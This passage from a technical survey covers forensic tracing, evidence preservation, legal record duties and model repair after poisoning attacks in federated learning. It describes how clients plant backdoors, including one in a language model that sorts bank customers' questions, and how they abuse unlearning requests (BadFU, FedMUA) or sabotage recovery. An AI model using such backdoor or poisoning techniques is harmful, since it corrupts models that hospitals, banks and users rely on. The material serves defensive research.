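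### Tracing during training

An operator can also collect evidence before an attack succeeds. *FLTracer* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking something that changes gradually, to predict how each client's updates should develop and detect sudden changes. When the server flags an update, it records the round, the likely type of attack and the part of the model that the attacker changed.

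In tests where clients' data differed, the method caught an average of 96.9% of malicious updates and flagged 2.7% of honest ones. It assumes that honest clients' data change slowly, so Zhang and colleagues accept that the server will reject some honest clients whose data change abruptly, as might happen when a hospital replaces its scanner. *Adaptive Incremental Provenance Analysis for Trustworthy Federated Learning* (Yao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) also tracks how updates develop and traces suspicious ones to their source.

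Records like these could support a later investigation. If FLForensics identifies a client as malicious and the training records show that the client's updates changed abruptly in the same period, the two results together are stronger evidence than either alone. But both methods can misclassify unusual data as an attack, so they may share a bias.

### Tracing through secure aggregation

*FedAttr* describes how a server can identify clients that trained on watermarked documents without permission, even though it doesn't collect their individual updates directly. The server obtains the total of the updates from a random group that includes a given client, and the total from another random group that excludes the client and has one fewer member. The difference between the totals is a rough estimate of the client's update. The server repeats this with other groups and averages the results to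 make the estimate more precise.

The owner of the documents adds the estimated update to the current global model and measures how much the watermark signal grows. One round gives only a weak signal, so the owner combines the results from several rounds. In tests, this identified every client that had used the documents, and no others, within five rounds. It added 6.3% to the training time.

But those clients followed the protocol, and Zhang and colleagues didn't set out to detect poisoning. A malicious client could try to distort the estimates by submitting different updates to different groups.

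The method also weakens the privacy it is meant to preserve. Zhang and colleagues limit what a single client's estimate reveals to the document owner. But the server collects at least two totals for every client and knows which clients were in each group. It therefore has more equations than unknown updates, and could usually solve for every client's exact update. Even an honest-but-curious server could do this, since it needs only the totals it receives under the protocol.

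## What evidence investigators can collect from devices, networks and servers

A high influence score points to a client as the source of an error. To expel a hospital or take someone to court, an operator must also show that nobody altered the records behind the score and that an attack explains the error better than an accident does. The evidence is spread across clients' devices, the network and the server, and much of it disappears soon after training.

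*On Exploring the Sub-domain of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Model Forensics* (Edwards, McCullough and colleagues, 2022) outlines AI model forensics, a field in which investigators examine the models left behind after an incident, along with logs, code, datasets and inputs, to work out what happened.

The field borrows five principles from digital forensics. Investigators should change the evidence as little as possible and document every known error in their process. They should use methods that scientists have published and accepted, get the same result each time they repeat a procedure, and have enough experience with the kind of data involved.

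FLForensics meets some of these principles. It has published error rates, and anyone with the same saved updates and settings can repeat the calculation. But its error rates come from simulations, and a defence lawyer could reasonably argue that forensic scientists have not yet accepted the method.

### Separating an attack from an accident

Edwards and colleagues imagine a hospital system that decides which patients need surgery. It suddenly starts making bad decisions, and several patients die. An attacker may have replaced the model or poisoned it gradually, or the model may have been malicious all along. But the cause could also be a software update, a fault in how the system prepares its data, or new input features that made the model less accurate. Edwards and colleagues also warn of adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered to fool an otherwise normal model.

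For a federated model, investigators could look for the following evidence.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Someone replaced the released model | The file differs from the version the operator released, and system logs may show a download |
| Clients poisoned the model during training | The trigger works on later saved versions of the global model but not on early ones |
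| The model was malicious from the start | The trigger works on every saved version |
| An altered input fooled a normal model | The same alteration usually has little effect on other inputs |
| A software change caused the error | The same model gives the right answer with the old software |

Edwards and colleagues recommend that operators store a hash of each released model offline and regularly compare it with the hash of the model in use to detect a replacement. In federated learning, the global model changes in every round, so the operator needs a hash for each round.

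Investigators can also use saved versions of the global model to find out when an attack happened. Suppose training took 1,000 rounds and the backdoor persisted once planted. Investigators first test the trigger on the model from round 500, then try round 250 if it works or round 750 if it doesn't. Each test halves the number of rounds left, so about ten tests are enough to find the round in which the backdoor appeared. If the attack success rate rose slowly, they will find a period instead of a single round.

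The server can keep these versions even under secure aggregation, because it always has the global model. They also take up little space. A model with 10 million parameters at two bytes each takes 20 MB, so 3,000 versions would fit in 60 GB.

In a phone system, identifying the round narrows the suspects to the phones that took part in it, if the server kept a list, though that could still be 6,500 phones. In a group of four hospitals that all take part in every round, identifying the round doesn't rule out any hospital, but investigators can compare its date with login records and known break-ins at each one.

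### What each place can yield

| Place | Possible evidence | What is often missing |
|---|---|---|
| Device | The local model, training examples, app and system logs, traces of malware | Temporary training files and older examples |
| Network | When a device connected, from which address, and how much it sent | The content of the update |
| Server | Client identities, versions of the global model, individual updates, records of aggregation and rejected clients | Individual updates, and in phone systems often identities too |

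The training data are often the most useful evidence on a device. A folder of scans with the same odd mark in one corner would be evidence of data poisoning, and the file dates might show when the scans arrived. But phones delete a lot of this evidence in normal operation, including their temporary training files. Some apps also discard old examples as new ones arrive, which saves storage and protects the user if someone steals the phone.

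If investigators can't get the suspect device, they may be able to examine a similar one. *Towards AI forensics* (Schneider and Breitinger, 2023) gives the example of buying a drone of the same type as one involved in an accident. This works for a federated model if every client receives an identical copy, but not if the suspect device has since adapted its copy to its owner or if the evidence is in the owner's data.

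Network evidence is weaker. An honest update and a poisoned one usually have the same number of entries, so they look alike once encrypted. If someone was already collecting traffic records, those records can still show that a device was online during a round, contradicting an owner who denies taking part. They might also show that 50 supposedly separate clients connected from one address, which would suggest Sybils, although an office or a mobile network can produce the same pattern.

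The server is the best place to observe the whole attack, but it often keeps the least evidence. Google's 2019 system deliberately kept no log of individual updates, and with secure aggregation the server never has them. Gboard's new system does store the phones' encrypted examples, but each upload has a list of permitted programs attached, and a forensic program that Google wrote after an incident would not be on the lists for earlier uploads. An operator that might need such a program would have to include it in the lists from the start.

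Investigators also depend on other companies for server evidence. Edwards and colleagues point out that they usually can't seize a cloud machine, because the data may be spread over many servers shared with other customers. They have to ask the cloud provider, possibly in another country, for copies and trust that the copies are complete.

The server's operator may also be a suspect. *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2026), a survey of accountability, notes that a dishonest server can alter updates, change how it combines them, or insert poisoned parameters directly. When the operator is a suspect, a log that only the server controls is poor evidence against a client.

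### Rebuilding a model from a device's memory

Some devices keep training their copy of a model after release, so testing the released version may not explain a dangerous mistake made by one of those copies. In *AI Psychiatry*, Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues (2024) present a tool that rebuilds the altered model from a snapshot of the device's memory.

One paper uses the example of a self-driving car that learns as it drives, misreads a traffic sign and crashes. Any stored copy of the car's model may be encrypted or held on a server abroad. Attaching test software to the running model could crash the model and destroy the evidence, so the investigator instead copies the contents of main memory and of the graphics card (GPU), where the model's weights usually are.

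GPU memory contains long runs of numbers with nothing to mark where one layer ends and the next begins. The tool uses main memory as a guide:

1. It finds the running Python program and searches the objects that Python keeps track of until it finds one with the structure of a neural network. This object gives the name and shape of each layer.
2. For each layer, it searches main memory for a record with the right name and shape. It discards records that the program has already released or that contain invalid addresses. The remaining record gives the location of the layer's weights, usually in GPU memory.
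3. It creates an empty model with the same layers on the investigator's computer and fills in the weights.

For example, the first layer of one network had the shape 3 × 3 × 3 × 32, or 864 weights. The tool found three candidate records. Only one had that shape, and it showed where the weights began.

Oygenblik and colleagues tested the tool on five kinds of neural network, each in three versions of TensorFlow and three of PyTorch, the two most popular software packages for training. The tool recovered every layer and every weight of all 30 models, the largest of which had 94.6 million weights. Each rebuilt model was exactly as accurate as the original. Recovery took from 74 seconds to about six hours.

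The rebuilt model allows investigators to use better tests for backdoors. In another experiment, the researchers planted backdoors in 24 traffic-sign models, using four kinds of trigger. Each trigger was meant to make the model see a speed limit sign. They then compared two detection methods:

| Method | What it needs | Backdoors found | Time per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEVA | Only the model's answers | 0 of 24 | 41 to 58 hours |
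| Neural Cleanse | The model's weights | 24 of 24 | About 1.5 hours |

For each possible label, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model give that label to any picture. If one label needs a much smaller pattern than the others, that label is probably the target of a backdoor. The method also flagged a second label that was not a backdoor target in four models. The paper's text reports 32 correct detections, but that count appears to include eight models that had no backdoor.

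The result strongly supports recovering the weights, though the paper compares only one method of each type. All 24 backdoors also had the same target, so a method that tended to flag speed limit signs anyway would have scored just as well. The paper lists no flags for the eight clean models, which should rule this out if the researchers tested them. But it also gives no running times for those models, so it isn't clear that they did.

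They also took snapshots every five minutes while two models were learning. The attack success rate was close to zero in the first four snapshots. When the poisoned data arrived, it jumped to about 98% in one model and 100% in the other, and it stayed there after the models went back to learning from clean data. A series of snapshots can therefore date an attack quite precisely, but most investigators will have only one snapshot, taken after the attack.

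### Using memory evidence in a federated round

Oygenblik and colleagues studied models that learn on a device without sending updates to a server. In principle, their tool could also help investigate a federated client. Suppose a weight in the global model is 1.0, and a snapshot shows that the client's training raised it to 1.1. The client should send +0.1. If the server received +5.0, something changed the update after training, as in model replacement. If the server received +0.1 but the model has a backdoor, investigators should look at the client's training data.

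To make this comparison, investigators would have to copy the memory after training ended and before the program deleted the local model. That might be possible at a hospital already under suspicion, but it is very unlikely on a phone that trained its model overnight weeks earlier.

The tool also needs a complete copy of memory, which trusted execution environments are designed to prevent. The experiments used a desktop computer running Linux with an Nvidia graphics card. Phones run different software, so someone would have to extend the tool to recognise how that software stores a model.

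### Signed updates and chained logs

Operators can collect better evidence if they prepare for an investigation before training starts. *RollupFL* (Chowdhury, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of records that works with any aggregation rule. For each update, the server records the client, the round, the time and a hash of the update. In the stronger version, the client also signs the update with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The server can't forge the signature, so it can't later invent an update and blame the client.

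The records form a chain. At the end of each round, the server computes

round hash = hash of (previous round hash, hash of this round's records, hash of the new global model)

so any change to an old record also changes every later round hash. In a toy version, each round hash is three times the previous one plus the new record, modulo 100. Starting from 0, the records 12, 45 and 30 give the hashes 12, 81 and 73. If someone changes the first record to 13, the hashes become 13, 84 and 82, and the last one no longer matches. Real hash functions make it practically impossible to find a different record with the same hash.

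A dishonest server could still change a record and recompute the whole chain. To prevent this, another party needs a copy of the latest hash. Chowdhury and colleagues use a blockchain, a ledger that many parties hold and no single party can rewrite. A few hospitals could get much of the same protection with fewer resources if the server sent each of them the round hash after every round.

If the operator also keeps the updates, an auditor can check the server's arithmetic. In the three-client example from the beginning, the clients' changes averaged +0.075, so the weight should have gone from 1.0 to 1.075. If the clients' signatures are valid but the recorded model has a weight of 1.3, the server didn't follow the averaging rule. A hash alone isn't enough for this check, because nobody can recover an update from its hash.

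Signing every update and writing it to the ledger slowed each round only slightly in absolute terms. With plain averaging, a round took 44 milliseconds without records, 50 with a simple log and 137 with the ledger. These times come from training a small digit-recognition model with 50 clients, 20 of which took part in each round. Chowdhury and colleagues expect the ledger to become a bottleneck with thousands of clients.

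The paper's main claim is that, with 30% of clients malicious, investigators could identify 95% of the attackers using the ledger and 65% using the simple log. This is harder to accept, because the paper doesn't explain why a signature would reveal more attackers. A valid signature shows only that someone with the client's key sent the update. To decide whether the update was malicious, an auditor has to look for signs such as a reversed direction or unusual size, which are the same in both kinds of record. The ledger's real advantage is that neither the server nor the client can easily dispute what the client sent.

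### Records under secure aggregation

Under secure aggregation, a client can sign only its masked update, which looks random to an investigator. Chowdhury and colleagues leave combining signatures with secure aggregation to future work. One possible approach is to use the commitments that Lycklama and colleagues used for length proofs. A client could later reveal its update and random mask, and investigators could check them against its commitment.

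A suspected hospital could use this to clear itself if it had kept its update. If three out of four hospitals reveal their updates, the server can subtract them from the total to get the fourth hospital's update, even if that hospital refuses to cooperate. This might be acceptable after a serious incident, but all four would lose the privacy that secure aggregation was meant to give them. Phones that have already deleted their updates can't take part.

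### From a client to a person

*Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* distinguishes between tracing an attack to a training example, a client, a round, the server or only the group as a whole. None of these identifies a person, so to accuse someone, investigators also have to connect the update to a key, the key to a device, and the device to whoever controlled it at the time.

Any of these links can fail. An intruder who steals a client's key can sign updates in its name, a case that Chowdhury and colleagues exclude from their tests. Malware can alter a phone's training data without the owner noticing. At a hospital, dozens of employees may have access to the training server. Investigators can sometimes identify the author of malicious software from its coding style, but the model itself gives little help because, as Edwards and colleagues note, a model file contains none of its author's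 code.

Suppose investigators trace a backdoor to one hospital and find scans with the trigger in its training folder. The scans might have come from an employee, an intruder or a public dataset that the hospital downloaded in good faith. Login records and traces of malware would help distinguish an employee from an intruder. Investigators can check for the public dataset by comparing its file hashes with those of the scans. A match would suggest that the hospital was a victim too, and other members should then check whether they used the same files.

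Device attestation makes it less likely that an update was handcrafted, but it doesn't show where the training examples came from or whether the device's owner knew about them. Even a perfect log of signed updates can't prove intent. An operator that only wants to protect its model may not need that proof, because it can suspend the client while it investigates, which requires much less evidence than a prosecution.

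### Legal duties to keep records

The EU's AI Act will require some operators to keep more records. As adopted in 2024, Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly data protection laws, require otherwise. Article 15 requires measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including data poisoning where appropriate.

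These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the Act, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national bodies to assess compliance. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

| High-risk systems | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
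| AI in regulated products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Standards will spell out what compliance means in practice, but by October only one of those for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management.

The logging rules may also be of limited help in tracing a poisoned update. Article 12 mainly covers monitoring how a system operates and doesn't mention updates from individual clients. A hospital group could probably log every diagnosis its model makes, as the Act requires, and still have no record of which client poisoned the model. The security duty in Article 15 is a better reason to keep updates, but it doesn't specify which records an operator needs. Both articles apply only to high-risk systems, which would not normally include a keyboard's word suggestions.

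### Legal duties to limit and delete them

Data protection law can limit the evidence available to investigators. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. These rules apply to stored updates only if the updates count as personal data.

In *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor and Spain's data protection agency advise operators not to assume that updates are anonymous. Operators have to assess case by case whether someone could extract information about an individual from them. The two regulators thought that reconstructing training data from updates would be impossible in most cases. Text attacks published since then suggest that this was optimistic for clients with little data, though it may still be right for a hospital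 that trains on thousands of notes at once.

The UK Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024) tells operators to consider attackers who can see a single client's update or watch the model change over time. If the updates could expose identifiable information, operators should add other privacy technologies. Secure aggregation is an obvious choice, but it makes it harder to trace an update to the client that sent it.

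The European guidance contains the same conflict. It recommends data minimisation but also suggests looking for statistical anomalies in clients' updates to detect poisoning, which is hard to do if the server can't see them. The GDPR allows organisations to process personal data for security, so keeping updates isn't automatically illegal, but the operator has to explain why it needs them, protect them and set a date for deleting them.

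An operator could reduce the conflict between preserving evidence and protecting privacy by keeping different records for different periods. Versions of the global model and round hashes reveal relatively little about any one client, so the operator could keep them for as long as the model is in use. It could encrypt individual updates from a few randomly chosen rounds, require two members of the group to agree before anyone decrypts them, and delete them after a fixed time. Signatures linked to a particular phone would also need a deletion date, because they can identify its owner. This is one reason not to put them on a blockchain, where nobody can delete them.

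An operator should decide when to delete the updates based on when it expects to discover an attack. If it trains a model in January, releases it in June and deletes the updates after six months, it has only about a month of real use in which to notice a backdoor and trace it.

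## Repairing a model after malicious clients are found

Once an operator identifies the malicious clients, it can refuse their future updates, but the updates it already accepted still affect the global model. Subtracting those updates doesn't undo the damage, because honest clients trained on the poisoned model in every later round.

### Why subtraction fails

Suppose a weight starts at 0 and a value of 1 best fits the honest clients' data. In each round, the honest clients' updates move the weight halfway to 1. In the first round they add 0.5 and an attacker adds 2.0, so the weight becomes 2.5. In the second round the attacker sends nothing, and the honest clients move the weight halfway to 1 again, from 2.5 to 1.75.

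If the server now subtracts the attacker's 2.0, the weight becomes −0.25. Without the attacker, it would have been 0.5 after the first round and 0.75 after the second. The honest clients had already undone part of the attack, so the subtraction removes that part a second time. *FedTrident* (2026) uses subtraction as an approximation and notes that the error is smaller if the server catches the attacker early.

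Replaying the honest clients' stored updates from the start has the same flaw, since 0 + 0.5 − 0.75 is also −0.25. In *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning* (2025), Wang, Ma and colleagues tested such a replay on handwritten digits. The resulting models misread 85 to 90% of the digits, about as many as guessing would, while retrained models misread 5 to 7%.

### Rolling back or retraining

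The simplest repair is to return to a version of the global model from before the attack and continue training without the malicious clients. If training took 1,000 rounds and the attack began in round 801, the operator has to repeat only 200 rounds. The operator needs saved versions of the global model but doesn't need saved updates from individual clients.

Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022) object in *FedRecover* that the server may not know when the attack began. Testing the trigger on saved versions shows only when the backdoor became noticeable, and the attackers may have started earlier. The operator should therefore restore an earlier version than the test indicates. If the attackers were active from the first round, as in the *FedRecover* experiments, there is no clean version to restore.

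Retraining from scratch without the detected clients avoids this problem. Jia and colleagues tried it after their hardest CIFAR-10 case, an edge-case attack in which FLForensics had missed two of 20 malicious clients. The attack success rate fell from 17.4% to 5.6%, and accuracy rose from 81.9% to 82.8%. The two remaining attackers may explain why the attack success rate didn't fall further, but a clean model might also misclassify some of the unusual pictures used in the attack.

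The drawback is that honest clients have to repeat all their work. For a phone keyboard model, that can take more than a month of training. By the time anyone discovers a backdoor, many phones will also have deleted the examples they trained on.

### How FedRecover estimates the missing updates

FedRecover also restarts training without the culprits, but the server estimates most of the honest clients' updates instead of requesting them. To do this, it needs the global model and every remaining client's update from every round of the original training. For each client and round, it calculates

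estimated gradient = stored gradient + Hessian × (recovered model − stored model)

As in FLDetector's predictions, the Hessian adjusts the gradient for the change in the model. In the example above, the honest clients' gradient is the weight minus 1, the learning rate is 0.5 and the Hessian is 1. The weight was 2.5 at the start of the second original round, so the server stored a gradient of 1.5. In the recovery, the weight at that point is only 0.5, so the estimate is

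1.5 + 1 × (0.5 − 2.5) = −0.5

The server multiplies this by the learning rate and subtracts the result, which raises the weight by 0.25 to 0.75, the value it would have had without the attacker.

The estimate is exact here because the gradient changes at a constant rate. In a neural network the rate varies, and the full Hessian of a model with a million parameters would have a trillion entries. The server therefore uses L-BFGS, a standard method that approximates the Hessian's effect from a few earlier rounds for which the server has both a stored gradient and a newly computed one. The server makes a separate approximation for each client. Cao and colleagues found that sharing one approximation among all clients, as FLDetector does, could leave the recovered model no better than guessing.

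Small errors would still build up over hundreds of rounds, so the server requests real updates at certain points:

1. It requests them in the first 20 rounds, to give L-BFGS something to work from.
2. After that, it requests them in every tenth round.
3. If any entry of an estimate is unusually large, it asks that client for the real update.
4. It requests real updates again in the last five rounds. In one test on shopping records, this reduced the error rate from 18% to 13%.

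In a run of 2,000 rounds, the scheduled requests add up to about 222 real updates per client, or 11% of the work of retraining, which is a saving of about 89%. Cao and colleagues measured savings of 88.5 to 88.9% for individual clients in one test, so unusually large estimates must have been rare. Such estimates became more common when clients' data differed more, which reduced the savings.

Models repaired with FedRecover were about as good as retrained ones. In one test, 40 of 100 clients had planted a backdoor that worked every time on handwritten digits. FedRecover and retraining both reduced the backdoor's success rate to 1%, and both resulting models had an error rate of 7% on ordinary digits. Cao and colleagues also proved a limit on how much the repaired model can differ from the retrained one, but the proof assumes a simpler kind of loss function than neural networks have.

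Storage is a bigger obstacle. For a small image model and a million clients that each take part in 100 rounds, the server would have to store about 100 TB. FedRecover needs data from every round, while tracing can work with a sample, so an operator that keeps only a few rounds to protect clients' privacy can't use FedRecover.

A server with clean data of its own could instead fine-tune the poisoned model. In Cao and colleagues' tests on digits, fine-tuning needed about 1,000 clean examples to match FedRecover, and it worked much worse when the examples had a different mix of digits from the clients' data.

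### Repair by adversarial updates

FedRecover is a form of federated unlearning, which removes the influence of a client or of particular records without retraining from scratch. Researchers developed many of these methods for people who want their data deleted, but an operator can also use them to remove attackers' influence.

*Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts from the poisoned model and tries to reverse the attack's effect. The server keeps only the last ten updates from each malicious client and averages them to estimate the direction in which that client was moving the model. It then uses a small clean dataset to search for the slight change to this average that would damage the model most. For ten rounds, the server moves the model in the opposite direction while honest clients train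 as usual. Another 40 rounds of ordinary training restore its accuracy.

The published formula appears to have a sign error. It treats updates as gradients, which a server subtracts during normal training, so subtracting the malicious clients' gradients again would push the model further in the same direction. The paper's description in words is safer to implement.

The table shows results for a backdoor in a digit-recognition model, with six malicious clients out of 20. FedEraser, an earlier method, keeps the size of each stored update but takes its direction from a new update. Crab is a faster version that uses selected rounds.

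| Method | Attack success rate | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial updates | 0.5% | 97.3% | 124 s |
| FedRecover | 0.5% | 90.4% | 744 s |
| FedEraser | 1.1% | 91.8% | 490 s |
| Crab | 0.8% | 93.7% | 338 s |
| Retraining | 0.3% | 97.8% | 406 s |

The new method was more than three times as fast as retraining and almost as accurate. On CIFAR-10, it reduced a backdoor's success rate from 88.2% to 1.3%, compared with 0.2% for retraining.

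FedRecover took longer than retraining here, probably because the server had to compute many estimates. It reduces the work clients do but doesn't necessarily save time. Its accuracy may have been lower partly because clients made five passes over their data per round, while FedRecover's formula is designed for single gradients.

Zhao and colleagues assumed that the operator had found every malicious client. Their results don't show what happens if some attackers remain and take part in the repair.

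### Attacks on the repair itself

Wang and colleagues studied attackers who behave honestly during the original training, escape detection, and then sabotage the recovery. Whenever the server requests real updates, they send ones that pull the model back towards its poisoned state. After the server had removed 20 malicious clients, 16 of the remaining 80 did this. With plain averaging, the model recovered by FedRecover still had a backdoor that worked 98% of the time. With the median or the trimmed mean, it worked at most 3% of the time, so an operator should use a robust rule like these during the repair even if the original training didn't. But when the attackers tried to reduce overall accuracy instead, the error rate under the median still rose from 11% to 39%.

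In Wang and colleagues' defence, the server accepts an estimated update if it is close enough to the client's stored updates, and otherwise requests a real one. This defence kept the backdoor's success rate at 1% or less. A second version, which compares the directions of updates, did slightly better, but its published rule accepts every estimate because it lets the server compare a stored update with itself. If the experiments used that rule, the server never contacted clients after the first five rounds, so attackers would have had little chance to interfere.

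Clients can also attack by asking the server to delete data. *BadFU* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a client that trains on two sets of pictures with the same trigger. One set has the attacker's label, and the other has the correct labels as camouflage, so their effects largely cancel out. After training, the client asks the server to remove the camouflage, which leaves only the backdoor.

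The attack worked even when the server retrained from scratch, because retraining removed the camouflage completely. In a test on CIFAR-10 with five clients, one of them malicious, the attack success rate rose from 22% to 99% after retraining and to 91% after FedEraser. Using the median during training didn't prevent the attack. The danger comes from letting clients choose which records to delete, since removing the whole client would have deleted the poisoned pictures too. But an operator can't simply refuse such requests, because a hospital, for example, may have to remove one patient's data at that patient's request.

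*FedMUA* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses removal requests to target a single person. For example, several banks train a credit model together, and one bank wants the model to give a rival's customer a low rating. It finds the records in its own data that most help the model rate this customer correctly. It then asks the server to unlearn certain features of those records, choosing the changes so that the records resemble the customer's but have a different label. When clients' data differed, similar attacks changed the model's answer for an average of 84% of targets on CIFAR-10 and 49% on handwritten digits. The server can defend against the attack by shrinking unusually large updates that follow a removal request, but an honest client with unusual data might also send a large update.

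### Testing whether the backdoor is gone

Investigators who know the trigger can measure the attack success rate before and after the repair. They should also test an unrepaired copy given the same amount of further training, because some backdoors fade on their own. *HermesHFL* (2026) describes such a comparison for a language model that sorts questions from bank customers. One client's 200 training examples all contained a nonsense trigger and the wrong label. After the server removed this client, the success rate dropped from over 90% to less than 1% with every method tested. In the copy where the server ignored the removal request, the rate stayed above 90% and later reached 100%.

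Testing for one trigger can't rule out a second backdoor. Neural Cleanse can search for unknown triggers and did well on the models recovered from memory, but Lu and colleagues found it unreliable on federated models. The tool missed a backdoor that a client had planted in the ordinary way, flagged a harmless label in a clean model, and gave different results when they repeated the test.

Comparing the repaired model's parameters with those of a retrained model doesn't reliably show whether the repair removed the malicious client's influence. *Effective and secure federated online learning to rank* (2024) points out that randomness in training makes it hard to tell whether a difference comes from the removed data. Membership inference is more useful for deletion requests, since it tests whether the model still reveals which records a client had. Removing a backdoor may still leave information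 about the same client's other data in the model.

Clients are even less able to check a removal. *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (Nguyen, Tuler de Oliveira et al., 2025) argues that they currently have no reliable way to do so. *PrivEraserVerify* (2026) proposes that each client create a fingerprint of its gradients during training and later use it to check whether its influence has gone. This might reassure a hospital that leaves voluntarily, but an operator shouldn't rely on an expelled attacker to report the result honestly.

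### Copies already on devices

Phones and hospital computers keep the old model until they download the repaired one. In *Jellyfish* (2026), the server sends the repaired model to all clients, and each one tests it on its own data. A client that finds a large drop in accuracy can request further repairs, and the server then sends the improved model to everyone. These tests can reveal harm to a particular client that average accuracy would hide, but a client that doesn't know the trigger can't use ordinary data to check for the backdoor.

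The operator can reduce the delay by sending out an older version without the backdoor while the repaired model is being prepared. It also needs to know which devices still run the poisoned version, since some may stay offline for months.

Devices that keep training their own copy of the model need that copy replaced too, because further training on clean data may not remove the backdoor. Replacing it also erases what it has learned about the device's user, and the device can relearn this only if it still has the training examples and can train on them again.

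### What it costs to remove the wrong client

If the operator removes an honest client, the model loses what it learned from that client's data. Cao and colleagues found that FedRecover stayed about as accurate as retraining even when the operator wrongly removed up to half of the honest clients. But the recovered and retrained models both lacked those clients' data, so this comparison doesn't show how much accuracy was lost by removing them. If one of four hospitals is the only one that treats a rare disease, a model repaired without it may no longer recognise that disease.

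The repair can also expose the removed client's data. Lu and colleagues cite research showing that someone with copies of the model from before and after a removal can compare them to learn about the deleted records. Every client that received both versions could try this, so removing a wrongly accused hospital might expose some information about its patients.

If an investigation later clears the client, the operator can readmit it and continue training from the repaired model. The operator could also rerun FedRecover with the client included, but only if it still has that client's updates.
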